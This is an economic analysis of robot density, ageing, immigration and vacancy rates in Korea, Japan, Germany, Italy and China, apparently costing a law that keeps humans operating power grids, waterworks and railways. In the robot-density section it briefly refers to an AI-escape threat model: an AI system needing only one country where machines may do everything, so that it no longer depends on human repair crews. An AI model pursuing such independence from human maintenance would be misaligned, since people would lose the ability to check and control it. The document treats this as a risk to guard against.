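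Birth rates matter far more after 2050. The UN assumes that Korea's fertility will recover from 0.73 children per woman in 2024 to 1.03 in 2050 and 1.30 in 2100, but İmrohoroğlu finds no clear reason for the expected recoveries. For Japan, adding or subtracting half a child per woman produces UN ratios for 2100 that are almost 60 points apart. Japan's own projections, which start from 2020 and vary both births and deaths, differ by about 10 points in 2050.

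For European countries, the choice of forecaster matters about as much. The OECD compares the two main sets of projections for 2050 and finds Eurostat's ratio 10 points below the UN's for Italy and Spain, and 8 points below for Germany. If the same differences held in 2054, Italy's ratio would be about 67 and Germany's about 52. Italy would still be much older than Germany, but only slightly older than China. These differences can shift quickly, as the OECD had found a gap of 12 points for Italy and Spain two years earlier. Eurostat (2026) has since replaced the projections the OECD used, so the gaps may have changed again.

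Migration probably explains much of the disagreement, since births will have little effect by 2050. Most immigrants arrive at working age, which lowers the ratio at once, although they grow old too. Eurostat's main projection also assumes that extra immigration will offset 10% of any decline in the working-age population. A country that refused to admit those extra immigrants would be older than Eurostat projects.

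Some countries' projections depend much more on migration than others'. The Vienna Institute projects populations for 2100 with and without migration. Spain's population would be 32% smaller without it than with it, Italy's 25% smaller and Germany's 22% smaller. The difference is only 8% for Japan and 5% for Poland, because the institute expects few people to move there anyway. A change in border policy would therefore affect the ratios for Japan and Poland less than Germany's, which is moderate partly because the forecast assumes that immigration will continue.

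Eurostat has no projections for Korea, Japan or China. Using its figures for Europe and the UN's for Asia would make the European countries look younger partly because the methods differ, so the UN's figures are better for comparing all nine countries. The UN figures also include expected immigration, so a ranking that starts from Germany's ratio and then gives Germany full credit for being open to foreign workers would count some of the same people twice.

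## What robot density does and does not measure

The old-age ratio bears on what human operators will cost, but the cost gap also depends on the machines that could replace them. The usual measure of a country's use of such machines is robot density, the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association, publishes it for more than 40 countries. The IFR collects data from nearly all the world's robot suppliers, directly or through national associations, and estimates how many robots are still in use at the end of each year.

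The table's 2023 figures come from IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024), and its 2024 figures come from IFR's next edition. The 2025 figures come from the September 2026 edition, as reported in Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*.

| Country | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 1,012 | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| Germany | 429 | 449 | 469 |
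| Japan | 419 | 446 | 452 |
| United States | 295 | 307 | 323 |
| China | 470 | 166 | 193 |
| World | 162 | 132 | 152 |

IFR's announcement of the 2024 figures lists Italy and Spain in the world's top 20 but doesn't give their robot densities. Switzerland was tenth with 294 and China 22nd with 166, so Italy's and Spain's densities must have been between those two figures.

Korea's density rose 21% in 2024 and fell 13% in 2025. If the number of robots had not changed, that fall would mean Korean factories took on about 14% more staff in a single year. They also installed 30,000 robots in 2025, close to their usual number, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The fall is more likely to reflect a change in the underlying data than a change in the factories. The world average also looks odd, because it rose 15% in 2025 while the averages for Asia, North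 America and the European Union each rose by 10% or less. Comparing countries within one edition is safer than comparing years across editions, and Korea has more than twice Germany's density in every edition.

The mix of industries also affects robot density. Suppose car plants everywhere use 1,500 robots per 10,000 employees and all other factories use 100. A country with a quarter of its factory workers in car plants has a density of 450, and a country with a tenth has 240, even though each type of factory is equally automated in both. Korea's two largest buyers of robots are its electronics and car industries.

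### China's fall from third to 22nd

In November 2024, IFR announced that China had overtaken Germany and Japan in robot density. China's density of 470, up from 402 a year earlier, put it third in the world behind Korea and Singapore. In the next edition of the ranking, China had a density of 166 and ranked 22nd.

China's robot density figure fell because IFR adopted updated labour market data from China's National Bureau of Statistics, which gave a far larger manufacturing workforce. China still had about 2 million robots in use, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan, and its factories installed 295,000 in 2024, 54% of the world total.

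On the new basis, China's robot density grew 17% in 2024 to 166 per 10,000 employees, so the 2023 figure would have been about 142, compared with 470 on the old basis. The revision therefore made the denominator about 3.3 times as large. With two million robots, the new density implies about 120 million manufacturing employees, while the old basis would have implied about 36 million.

China's 2025 figure of 193, which ranks it 19th, uses employment data from the national economic census, according to Interempresas. The earlier figure of 470 was based on less than a third of China's factory workers. The correction moves China from second place to last among the five main countries in this comparison, which matters for any ranking that includes density.

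Density is also the wrong measure for one of the dangers described earlier, that an AI system might need only one country where machines are allowed to do everything. In that case, the number of robots in the country and its ability to build more would matter more than the number of people working beside them. Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000 of the 354,000 robots installed in China in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The government's current five-year plan puts robotics at the centre of industry, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

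### Whether ageing leads to robots

Robot density and ageing are not independent. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, argue that firms buy robots partly because their workforce is ageing. In their model, middle-aged and younger people do the manual production work and older people do the supporting work. As a country ages, manual workers become scarce and their wages rise. A firm automates a task once

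W ÷ A > P,

where W is the wage, A is a worker's output relative to a machine's, and P is the yearly cost of renting the machine. In other words, firms automate when the cost gap is positive.

"Demographics and Automation" tests whether countries that age faster adopt more robots. It covers 60 countries between 1993 and 2014 and measures adoption by the yearly change in the number of robots per thousand industrial workers. It measures ageing by the change in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55. It uses the change from 1990 to 2025, which is partly a forecast, because a robot lasts about 12 years and a firm buying one has to plan ahead.

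Ageing alone accounts for about 35% of the variation between countries in robot adoption. This is a correlation, and does not mean that ageing caused a third of the robots. An extra 20 points of ageing, roughly the difference between Germany and the United States, was associated with three more robots per thousand workers over the whole period, after controlling for region, income, population, schooling and initial age structure. This is half the actual gap in robots between the two countries. Further controls reduce the estimate by about a quarter.

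Robots and ageing could be correlated even if ageing does not cause robot adoption. For example, workers might leave places where machines have taken the jobs, which would make those places older. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which robots bought decades later cannot have affected. This gave a slightly higher estimate of ageing's effect on robot adoption. Two other checks support their explanation. Ageing before 1990 does not predict later robot adoption, and ageing is not associated with more imports of computers or hand-operated machine tools, as it might be if ageing countries simply bought more equipment generally. The effect is also strongest in industries that depend on middle-aged workers and have tasks suited to robots, which Acemoglu stressed to MIT News as evidence of causation.

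Birth rates could still be a proxy for something else, since a country where births fell quickly after 1960 may also have industrialised quickly. Korea is the obvious example. The result holds in various tests for Korea's influence, although some of the estimates are smaller. It also holds when each country is compared with itself in two periods, 1993–2005 and 2005–2014, but with wider margins of error. These checks are good evidence that ageing causes some robot adoption, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

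The evidence from within the United States is weaker. Acemoglu and Restrepo had no count of robots by area, so they looked at which of 722 local labour markets had at least one integrator, a firm that installs and maintains robots. About 20% did. Using past birth rates, they estimated that ten points more ageing raised the chance of having an integrator by 6.45 percentage points. Without the birth rates, the estimate is only about 1.5 points and hard to distinguish from zero. They reasonably explain this by the fact that people move between American towns far more readily than between countries, but the American result depends heavily on the method.

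*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives a simpler version of the finding, that the countries with the highest old-age ratios also have the most robots per worker. This does not hold for the countries compared here. Italy's old-age ratio is well above Korea's, yet Korea's robot density in 2024 was at least four times Italy's. Korea fits the pattern only if ageing is measured by how fast the age structure is changing, including expected future change. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the ratio of people over 65 to everyone younger had no additional explanatory power once they included their own measure. Japan can't help settle the question because they excluded it, as the IFR had changed its definition of a robot there in 2000.

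A later study of individual firms, *Aging Economies and AI Adoption* (Nguyen, 2026), used World Bank surveys of 89,380 firms in 144 countries, in which managers described their recent innovations in their own words. A language model sorted the answers and identified 1,656 firms (1.9%) that had brought AI, automation or robots into production. Where the old-age ratio was ten points higher, firms were 0.6 percentage points more likely to have done so, about a third of the average rate. The effect appeared in manufacturing and in large firms. The estimate for advanced economies is imprecise, so the results are more informative about countries such as Thailand or Brazil than about Germany and Japan.

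Nguyen also cites research in which ageing reduces patenting because an older population wants fewer new products. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robot patents make up a larger share of all patents in ageing countries. Both results can hold, since an ageing country could invent less overall and still devote a larger share of its inventive effort to replacing workers.

If ageing does lead to robots, a ranking that adds robot density to the old-age ratio counts some of the same ageing twice.

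### Whether robots make a mandate dearer or cheaper

High robot density could indicate that a human-operation mandate would be expensive. Firms buy robots where people cost more than machines, so labour costs are probably high in a country with many robots. The country also has engineers and installers who could adapt machines to new tasks, and managers who are used to replacing workers with machines. A utility there would have more to gain from replacing its human operators.

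But robots could also make a mandate cheaper. Once a car plant has automated its welding, some of the welders could work in substations and waterworks instead. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots in the United States reduced employment and wages mostly for people aged 35 to 54, with mild effects on those over 55. Utilities would be glad to hire the 35-to-54-year-olds, who are used to manual work and have at least a decade left before they retire.

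Korea has enough factory workers for this to matter. It installs about 31,000 robots a year, so a working life of 12 years gives a stock of about 370,000. At the 2025 density, that implies about 3.5 million manufacturing employees. A mandate covering 1% of all Korean jobs would require the equivalent of one-twelfth of that manufacturing workforce.

Factories release workers while the number of robots is rising, so a high density does not mean that they are releasing workers now. Korean installations have been flat since 2019. If they stay flat, by 2031 every new robot will replace one that has worn out, and further releases will depend on each new robot doing more than the old one did. IFR expects investment by car makers to take effect in 2027 and 2028, which may delay this. The high pay in Korean electricity and gas gives no sign that spare factory workers have made operators there cheap.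 But pay scales and barriers to entry could explain that pay just as well as scarcity could, and water and waste pay no such premium. On balance, Korea looks more like a country where a mandate would be expensive, though the pay figures support that conclusion better than robot density does.

Germany is harder to judge, because density also rises when factories cut staff. On roughly Germany's scale, 300,000 robots and 6.68 million employees give a density of 449. If 280,000 employees lost their jobs and nobody bought an extra robot, the density would be 469, the same increase Germany recorded in 2025. Those job losses would leave mechanics and electricians available for other work, whether or not robots had replaced them, but the same increase from new robots in factories that kept their staff would leave none. German factories installed 8% fewer robots in 2025 than in 2024, and IFR notes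 that the car industry's share is falling, but neither fact is enough to tell the two situations apart.

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that robots free many operators in either country. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, robots that a country develops and adopts because its workforce is ageing never reduce wages, whereas robots that firms adopt because technology has improved elsewhere can reduce both wages and employment. Korea and Germany are among their main examples of ageing countries that turned to robots, so many robots there may be doing work for which firms could no longer find people. A robot that replaces a retired welder, for example, does not free anyone to work for the grid company.

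The age and trade of the workers whom robots replace also matter. Deng, Mueller and colleagues (2023) argue that robots affect workers very differently depending on their age and occupation, and that societies short of young workers gain more from robots that replace the young. A 20-year-old production worker replaced by a robot could become an apprentice at a utility, while a 62-year-old may retire before qualifying for high-voltage work.

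If released workers matter most, China may be better placed than Korea despite its low density. China's density rose by 147% between 2020 and 2025, from about 78 to 193. As an illustration, if each additional robot did the work of two people, together they would have done the work of about 2.8 million. China still has around 120 million factory employees whose jobs robots might take over by the 2040s. A ranking that treats high density as a source of spare operators would give China almost no credit for these employees.

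### Power grids, waterworks and railways

Factory robots are a poor guide to automation in infrastructure. The electronics, car, and metal and machinery industries accounted for 72% of the robots installed in China in 2025, according to Xinhua. A typical robot in these factories stays in one place and repeats a movement on parts that always arrive in the same position. A crew repairing a power line after a storm has to reach the damage, work out what broke, and deal with a fallen tree, a leaning pole and a loose cable.

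Much of the equipment that replaces operators in infrastructure is not an industrial robot. A waterworks can use remote-controlled valves, sensors and automatic pumps to cut its night shift from five people to none without adding to the robot count. Ageing may not encourage the use of this equipment as it does factory robots, since Acemoglu and Restrepo found no effect on computers. Nguyen also found a different pattern for software. Among firms that explicitly mentioned AI, service companies were more likely than manufacturers to have adopted it. Robot density could therefore be low in a country with highly automated control rooms, or high in one whose grid still depends on large crews.

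Ageing may nevertheless put pressure on utilities. Acemoglu and Restrepo found in American census data that utilities, like construction and heavy manufacturing, rely more than most industries on middle-aged and younger workers. As these workers become scarce, utilities will want to replace them with machines, but they can do so only to the extent that machines can handle the repairs.

The share of substations, pumping stations and treatment works that run with nobody on site would be a better measure than robot density. It is also more clearly related to cost, because a law that puts people back on a site will cost money if the owner has already found it cheaper to leave the site empty. Each round-the-clock position takes 4.7 people to fill, so returning one operator to each of 1,000 unstaffed sites would take 4,700 people. A law that reserved only repairs for people would not require these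 extra staff, because human crews already drive out to the sites.

For railways, the equivalent is the share of route length on which trains run without a driver. Engineers grade the automation of urban lines from 0 to 4, and at grade 4 a train needs no staff on board. Seoul's Shinbundang line and Nuremberg's U3 run without drivers. Metro tracks are closed to other traffic, but a freight line may have level crossings, animals and fallen branches, so a comparison should count metros and main lines separately. Otherwise a country with several new metros would look ready to automate railways that still need drivers.

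Field staff per 100 kilometres of pipe or power line would capture every kind of automation, because it counts the people who remain. The count would have to include contractors, or a company could appear to have automated its repairs when it had only outsourced them. Mountains and old pipes also require more staff, so changes over time within one country would be more informative than differences between countries. A narrower option is to count robots per 10,000 utility workers, since the IFR data that Acemoglu and Restrepo used cover utilities separately. This would still miss automated valves and pumps.

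None of these measures shows how much of the repair work machines do, which matters most for a mandate that covers repairs. Suppose two grid companies each leave 95% of their substations unstaffed and each have 1,000 faults a year. One sends human crews to all of them. The other sends crews to 500 and robots to the rest, because the robots are cheaper. Only the second would have to hire people if the law required human repair. The share of faults that companies fix without sending a person would show this difference.

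## Whether immigration could supply the operators

A country short of operators could recruit them abroad, so openness to immigration might make a human-operation mandate cheaper. Openness here means how readily a country admits foreign workers and lets them stay. Possible measures are the share of residents born abroad, the number of people who arrive each year to work, and the rules on entry and settlement. The choice matters because Korea looks nearly closed on one of these measures and more open than Germany on another.

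### Three measures of openness

Germany has the largest immigrant population of the five main countries. Its foreign-born share was 19.1% in 2024, according to the Spanish Institute for Migration Analysis' *International Migration Outlook, 2025*, which draws on OECD data. Italy has more than 6 million migrants, or about 11% of its population, according to a UN count reported by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The chart site Voronoi gives 3.8% for Korea and 2.5% for Japan, against an OECD average of 14.7%. China is at the bottom, with Cuba and Madagascar, in the UN figures behind the *List of sovereign states by immigrant and emigrant population*. China's 2020 census counted about 846,000 foreigners, or 0.06% of the population.

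These shares are only roughly comparable. The Migration Policy Institute's *Immigrant and Emigrant Populations by Country of Origin and Destination, Mid-2024 Estimates* explains that the UN counts non-citizens where a country doesn't record birthplaces. This leaves out foreign-born people who have become citizens. The omission can be large in a country like Italy, where more than 210,000 people acquired citizenship in 2024, according to 9colonne's *Migration in transition*. Korea's share also varies by source. The Korea Times' *Long-term foreign residents increase to record high of 2.58 mil* (2025) puts it at about 5%, using census data on foreigners who stay for at least three months.

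The figures for yearly arrivals in the table come from the OECD's country notes for 2024 and, for Italy, from 9colonne. The last column is the total of long-term labour migrants, temporary and seasonal workers, and trainees.

| Country | Migrant share of population | Long-term arrivals per 1,000 residents | Admitted for work per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 19.1% | 7.0 | 0.9 |
| Italy | about 11% | 2.9 | – |
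| Korea | 3.8% | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Japan | 2.5% | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| China | under 0.1% | – | – |

Korea and Japan do well in the last column because they admit most of their foreign workers on temporary permits or as trainees. The OECD leaves both groups out of its long-term figure. Germany does badly because citizens of other EU countries need no permit. They and others with free movement made up 47% of Germany's long-term arrivals, and counting all of them as workers would raise its figure from 0.9 to 4.2. Some of them are children or students, so the true figure is in between. The column also counts a farmhand who comes for one harvest the same as an engineer who stays for life.

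Entry rules don't follow either set of numbers. Germany has no overall limit on skilled workers from outside the EU, yet few come. Japan makes entry easy for skilled workers, with fast processing and low fees, but its conditions for permanent residence are strict by OECD standards, according to the OECD's *Recruiting Immigrant Workers* (2024). Migrants usually have to live there for ten years before they qualify. The Migration Policy Institute says Japan and Korea have both quietly widened their work visas while keeping the path to permanent settlement narrow.

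### Korea's unfilled quota

Korea's main route for manual workers is the Employment Permit System, which lets understaffed small and medium-sized firms hire foreigners on the non-professional E-9 visa. The government raised the yearly quota from 69,000 in 2022 to 165,000 in 2024, then cut it to 130,000 in 2025 and 80,000 in 2026. The number of E-9 workers in the country still kept rising and reached a record 287,424 in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Number of foreign workers under Employment Permit System hits record high* (2026). The quota limits only new permits, and workers who came earlier stay for several years.

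The Centre for the Study of Labour and Mobility's *Korea downsizes its welcome mat for migrant workers* (2025) reports that employers had used only 48,668 permits by the end of November 2025, or 37% of that year's quota. At that pace the full year would come to about 53,000, well within the smaller quota for 2026, so the cut may have kept nobody out. The government attributes the cut to a clear decline in manufacturing and construction vacancies, according to Asia Business Daily's *80,000 Foreign Workers to Be Introduced Next Year* (2025). Demand was already weak in 2024, when the quota was at its peak. Kabar's *No. of foreigners entering S. Korea for work shrinks for 1st time* (2025) reports that arrivals of non-professional workers fell by 21.5% that year.

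Korea's unused places for foreign workers don't show that it is open to foreign operators, either. The system is meant for smaller firms, so a large power company could not simply have taken the 81,000 places left over in 2025. The 2026 quota sets aside 50,000 places for manufacturing, 10,000 for agriculture and livestock, 7,000 for fisheries, 2,000 for construction and 1,000 for services, with another 10,000 for any permitted sector that needs them.

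Korea does have one visa aimed at work of this kind. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Justice Adjusts Skilled Worker Visa Quota to 33,000* (2026) mentions a trial scheme for electricians who work on transmission lines. The trial shows that the government will recruit abroad for high-voltage work when it sees a need. The 33,000 visas in the headline are for experienced workers who want to move up from temporary status. Even if all of them went to E-9 workers, only about one in nine E-9 workers would get one in 2026.

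### Japan's growing intake

Japan brings in manual workers through two linked programmes, the Technical Intern Training Programme and the Specified Skilled Worker system. Interns officially come to learn a trade, and 456,618 of them were in the country at the end of 2025, according to *Japan’s Foreign Population Rises Above 4 Million for the First Time*. From April 2027, Employment for Skill Development will replace the intern programme. The new scheme openly aims to fill labour shortages and prepares people for the Specified Skilled Worker system. That system has a lower tier with a five-year limit and an upper tier that workers can renew indefinitely and that allows them to bring their families. By 2024 it covered 16 fields, and the OECD lists railways and road transport among the latest additions.

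The number of foreign residents in Japan rose by 356,418 in 2025, to 4.13 million. That increase is about half the 700,000 working-age people Japan is losing in an average year, although some of the newcomers are children or students. Foreigners make up a larger share of the young people utilities would want to recruit. The Star's *Foreign residents make up 9.5 per cent of people in 20s* (2026) reports that they were 3.0% of the population in 2025 but 9.5% of people in their twenties. Bernama's *FOREIGN RESIDENTS MAKE UP 9.5 PCT OF PEOPLE IN 20S IN JAPAN* (2026) reports that the government has also drafted a plan to accept up to about 426,000 foreign workers in the two years from fiscal 2027.

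Japan is meanwhile making it harder for foreigners to stay. In an outline, the Cabinet Secretariat proposes revising the livelihood test for permanent residence and perhaps adding a course in Japanese and the country's rules. It suggests that foreigners should in principle live in Japan for ten years before naturalisation, up from five. The government would keep considering whether to suspend intake in particular fields, while employers in those fields try to save labour and recruit at home. Utilities required to use human operators ought to have a better claim to foreign workers than firms that are free to automate.

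Researchers at the Japan International Cooperation Agency, the state aid agency, estimate that 5.91 million foreigners will be working in Japan in 2040 at the current pace, almost a million fewer than the economy would need to grow by 1.24% a year, The Japan Times reports. The gap is more than double their 2022 estimate because they allowed for slower growth in Vietnam, Myanmar and Cambodia, where many of the workers come from.

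The shortfall of a million workers is measured against a growth target, so it is not a forecast of unfilled jobs. Such estimates depend heavily on assumed productivity. The OECD points out that JICA's 2022 model gave a total labour shortage in 2040 of 14 million with low productivity growth, 5 million with medium growth and none with high growth. The OECD also objects to the target, because a shrinking population can maintain its living standards with less total growth. The projected supply is arguably more surprising than the shortfall, since 5.91 million foreign workers would be over 9% of the 63 million people METI expects to be in work in 2040, up from about 3% in 2023.

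### Germany, Italy and China

German employers can hire EU citizens freely. Under the Skilled Immigration Act, they can also hire workers from outside the EU who have a recognised qualification or, in many occupations since 2024, enough experience and a high enough salary. Yet the OECD reports that only 11% of Germany's 586,000 long-term arrivals in 2024, or about 64,000 people, were labour migrants.

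Slow paperwork probably explains part of this. In a migration report by the Catholic aid organisation Malteser (2025), the head of the employers' confederation calls lengthy administrative procedures the main obstacle to bringing immigrants into work. The president of the welfare association Caritas wants faster recognition of foreign qualifications because many immigrants work below their skill level. Germany may therefore have foreign electricians working in warehouses, and could gain operators by recognising their training.

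Arrivals have been falling, however. Germany's long-term intake was 669,000 in 2022, according to an earlier OECD note. Mauer (2026) reports in *Zuwanderungsmonitor September 2026* that the foreign population shrank slightly in August 2026, by about 2,500. One month is weak evidence of a trend, but a lasting fall would undermine the assumption of continued immigration that keeps Germany's projected old-age ratio moderate.

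Italy sets immigration quotas by decree for three years at a time. The decree for 2026 to 2028 allows 497,550 entries, including 164,850 in 2026, and more than half of the 2026 places are for seasonal work, mainly in farming and tourism. The quotas don't measure actual arrivals, many of which fall outside them. Italy's long-term intake, which includes families and refugees, was 248,800 in 2025, up 46% in a year. The OECD attributes part of the rise to wider labour migration routes and planned admissions in sectors with shortages, according to EconoTimes' *OECD Reports Second Straight Decline in Permanent Migration* (2026).

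China has no national programme for foreign manual workers on the scale of Korea's or Japan's. Its work-permit system sorts foreigners into three classes and favours the most qualified. Since October 2025 China has also offered the K visa to young people in science and technology. Some southern border districts admit Vietnamese and Burmese workers on short permits. In 2020 the government published draft rules that would have made permanent residence easier to obtain, and the public reacted angrily.

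China has needed foreign workers less because nearly 300 million of its rural people work outside farming. A utility in Shanghai can recruit in poorer provinces much as a German one can recruit in Romania. This supply will shrink as the countryside ages, and immigration could hardly replace it. A mandate covering 1% of China's jobs would need over 7 million people, more than eight times the number of foreigners counted in its last census.

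### Hiring migrants as operators

Temporary permits suit jobs that people can learn quickly. Suppose a grid company recruits foreigners on five-year permits for work that takes three years to learn. Each recruit works as a qualified operator for two years before going home. To keep 100 qualified operators, the company has to recruit 50 people a year and have 150 in training at any time. If recruits stayed for 40 years, it would need fewer than three a year and about eight in training. Foreign crews for high-voltage work are therefore practical only if they can settle or if they arrive already qualified.

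Japan would find it difficult to recruit operators who are already qualified. According to the OECD, recent labour migrants there have no way to certify the skills they acquired abroad. Large Japanese firms also prefer to hire people straight from school or university and train them for decades, so a 35-year-old lineman from Indonesia has missed the usual point of entry. Pay in Japan also rises steeply with age. Full-time male workers in their early fifties earn 57% more than those in their early thirties, compared with 36% more in the United States. A migrant who stays for five years gets the low starting wage and leaves before the later raises.

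Language matters more in power line work than on an assembly line, because a crew that misunderstands which cable the control room has switched off can be killed. Operators who talk to the public or to emergency services need to be fluent, including on night shifts. Railways could therefore use foreign staff for track maintenance long before using them as signallers.

Citizenship rules restrict only some of these jobs. In 1996 the European Court of Justice ruled that Luxembourg could not reserve posts in water, gas and electricity distribution for its own citizens, except where a post involved public authority or the general interests of the state. A German or Italian utility therefore generally cannot reject a Romanian applicant because of nationality, though the ruling doesn't protect people from outside the EU. Korea lets foreigners hold public posts but excludes them from work bearing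 on national security. The Japanese government has long held that officials who exercise public authority must be Japanese, which could matter in waterworks because municipalities run most of them. Replacing a pump is unlikely to count as exercising public authority, so the restriction should affect managers more than crews.

Governments may still want citizens at the most important substations because they fear sabotage by other states. That concern is separate from the one behind a human-operation mandate, because an AI system that depends on human repair crews does so regardless of their citizenship.

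The ageing countries also compete for many of the same people. China and Vietnam are among the top three sources of newcomers to both Korea and Japan, and Romania is a leading source for both Germany and Italy. Japan's largest foreign group is Chinese citizens, who number about 900,000. By the 2040s China will be much older and may want to keep its workers. If Korea and Japan then bid against each other for Vietnamese electricians, both could pay more and neither would gain much from opening its borders wider.

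### Whether migrants free citizens for the posts

An economist could reply that utilities don't need to hire migrants or get them licensed for high-voltage work. If foreigners work in factories, farms and care homes, citizens who would have worked there can become operators. Korea already had 1.1 million foreign workers in late 2025, nearly four times the 288,000 operators that a mandate covering 1% of its jobs would require. If one in four of them freed a Korean who then became an operator, that would fill almost all the posts.

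One in four is probably too generous for the E-9 workers. They work for firms that were short of Korean staff, so many of their jobs would otherwise have stayed empty or disappeared. A Vietnamese worker who keeps a small foundry open doesn't free a Korean for other work if no Korean would have taken the job. E-9 workers help more indirectly, because without them some foundries would have raised pay and drawn Koreans away from other employers, including utilities. Eighty per cent of E-9 workers are in manufacturing, and any Koreans they free in industrial suburbs may also be unwilling to move to work at a dam.

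Recruiting migrants for care work is more promising, since care competes with utilities for recruits. The OECD's *International Migration Outlook 2026* (2026) has a special chapter on using labour migration to address shortages in long-term care. Foreign domestic workers could also help by letting parents take full-time jobs. Korea ran a small trial of this and decided in December 2025 not to expand it.

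Immigration also makes the economy larger without adding many mandated posts. In the earlier example, a country that lost a quarter of its workers and a quarter of its GDP paid 1.32% of GDP for its mandate. If immigrants replaced half the missing workers, and this halved both the fall in GDP and the rise in operators' pay, the mandate would cost $17.4 billion out of a GDP of $1.75 trillion, or 0.99%. This saving is possible even if no immigrants become operators, but they must be about as productive as the workers they replace, which is unlikely where qualified immigrants do unskilled work.

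It is mostly true that immigration lowers the cost of requiring human operators, but the effect is weaker and slower than one would expect from the number of arrivals. It also depends on how capable machines become. If robots take over factory and care work in the 2040s, citizens will be free to become operators even if no migrants come, and openness to immigration will matter less. Immigration would help most if robots remain poor at physical work, but in that case human operators would cost little more than machines.

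### Openness today and in 2045

Yearly arrivals are a poor guide to immigration even in the near future. Newtalk's *全球移民大逆轉* (2026) reports that Britain took in about 740,000 permanent migrants in 2023 and fewer than 300,000 in 2025, after the government tightened work visas and stopped some workers from bringing their families. Italy's intake fell by 16% in 2024, according to the OECD (2025), before its 46% jump in 2025. A ranking of Italy and Britain by change in intake would have reversed within a few years.

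Changes over decades can be larger still. West Germany recruited foreign "guest workers" from 1955, among them Korean miners and nurses from the 1960s, and stopped most recruitment in 1973. Many stayed, and their families joined them. Korea has since gone from sending workers abroad to importing them. Japan, which had a reputation for being closed, more than quadrupled its foreign workforce in 15 years.

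The foreign-born share is steadier because people who have settled don't leave when a government changes the quota. It favours Germany, where many of today's immigrants will still be working in 2045 (a 30-year-old will be 50) and their children will have grown up speaking German and can train for any licence. Workers who come to Korea on E-9 visas now will normally have gone home long before then, so Korea would have to replace each of them several times.

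Korea would also need many more immigrants to offset its ageing. Hwang, Yang and colleagues, writing for the OECD, model a rise in net immigration from 30,000 a year to 250,000 by 2040. Korea's working-age population is projected to shrink by roughly 440,000 a year until 2050, so even net immigration of 250,000 a year would replace little more than half the loss if every immigrant were of working age. Japan's experience suggests that such an increase is possible within 15 years, but successive governments would have to keep admitting people after the first recession.

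China is the easiest of the five to predict because of its size. For foreign residents to make up even 3% of its population, as they now do in Japan, China would need about 42 million of them. The United States, which has more migrants than any other country, has 52.4 million.

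## Vacancies today and labour forecasts to 2040

Foreign recruits matter most where employers can't find enough people at home. The usual evidence of a shortage is the vacancy rate, the share of posts that are vacant. Trading Economics' *Germany Job Vacancy Rate* gives Eurostat's definition of a vacancy as a paid post that is new, unoccupied or about to fall empty, and for which the employer is actively looking for a candidate.

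The rate depends on how often posts fall empty and how long they stay empty. In a workplace of constant size,

v = s × d,

where v is the vacancy rate, s is the share of staff who leave each year, and d is the average time, in years, that the employer takes to replace one of them. Suppose a restaurant chain and an electricity company each have 1,000 posts. The restaurants lose 400 people a year and replace each one in two weeks. The electricity company loses 30 and needs six months to replace each. Both have about 15 empty posts at any time, a rate of 1.5%, but only the electricity company has trouble recruiting.

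Low pay can raise the vacancy rate because staff leave sooner and fewer people apply. A boom also raises it, since growing firms create posts faster than they can fill them. A low rate can mislead too, because a town that abolishes a waterworks job to save money no longer reports a vacancy, even if the work goes undone.

Korea publishes three measures of labour shortage that are easy to confuse. Employers there had 143,952 vacancies in November 2025, according to CEIC's *South Korea Job Vacancies*, which republishes labour ministry data. That is about 0.7% of posts. In another ministry survey, firms report how many more people they need to operate normally. The April 2026 figure was 467,000 people, or 2.4%, according to *Jeju Province's Employment Rate Hits Nationwide High of 71.9%* (Jung, 2026). In early 2025, firms tried and failed to fill 7.7% of job openings, according to Asia Business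 Daily's *Domestic Companies to Hire 470,000 in Q2 and Q3 This Year* (2025). The 0.7% is the closest equivalent to Germany's vacancy rate of 2.4%, and is less than a third of it. Comparing Germany's rate with the 7.7% instead would make Korea's shortage look much the worse of the two.

### Electricity, water, transport and telecommunications

The Japanese figures in the table come from the labour ministry, 厚生労働省, and the Korean ones from CEIC. The German and Italian rates come from Eurostat, as listed in Trading Economics' *Job Vacancy Rate*.

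| Country | All industries | Electricity, gas and water | Transport | Information and communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, June 2025 | 2.6% | 0.3% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Korea, November 2025 | about 0.7% | 926 vacancies | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| Germany, autumn 2025 | 2.4% | – | – | – |
| Italy, autumn 2025 | 1.7% | – | – | – |

Only the European vacancy rates share a single definition, including the 0.8% for both Spain and Poland in Euronews' *Over 1 million jobs are vacant in Germany* (2025). Japan divides unfilled openings by the number of employees instead of by all jobs, filled and unfilled, but this makes little difference: 4.1% by Japan's method is 3.9% by the other. Japan also groups transport with postal services, and Korea groups it with warehousing.

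The German and Italian totals do not show utilities separately. Eurofound's *Job vacancy rates in the information and communication sector and business economy* (2026) reports that shortages of skilled labour are holding back information and communications across the EU, but this sector includes software as well as telephone networks. Trends within European industries will also be harder to follow because the EU's vacancy statistics switched to a new industry classification in early 2026, according to the European Central Bank. China has no comparable vacancy rate by industry. Its labour ministry has published the number of openings per applicant at city job centres, which excludes jobs that employers advertise elsewhere.

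Japanese electricity, gas, heat and water companies had only about 800 unfilled posts. Korean electricity and gas companies had 57, which would be a vacancy rate of about 0.1% even if the industry employed only 50,000 people. The other 869 Korean vacancies were in water, sewage and waste. If that industry employs between 100,000 and 200,000 people, its vacancy rate is between 0.4% and 0.9%.

These low vacancy rates are good evidence that utilities can fill the posts they advertise today, but not that they have all the people they need. In Japanese water and sewerage, the number of field workers is shrinking even though few posts are vacant. The rates also exclude contractors. Japan's construction industry, which includes some of them, had a vacancy rate of 3.5%.

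Transport is much shorter of staff. In Japan its vacancy rate rose by one percentage point in a year, and the rate for drivers and machine operators across all industries rose from 4.3% to 6.7%. Japanese transport is already close to the 5% vacancy rate that the earlier cost example assumed for mandated posts once the population had aged.

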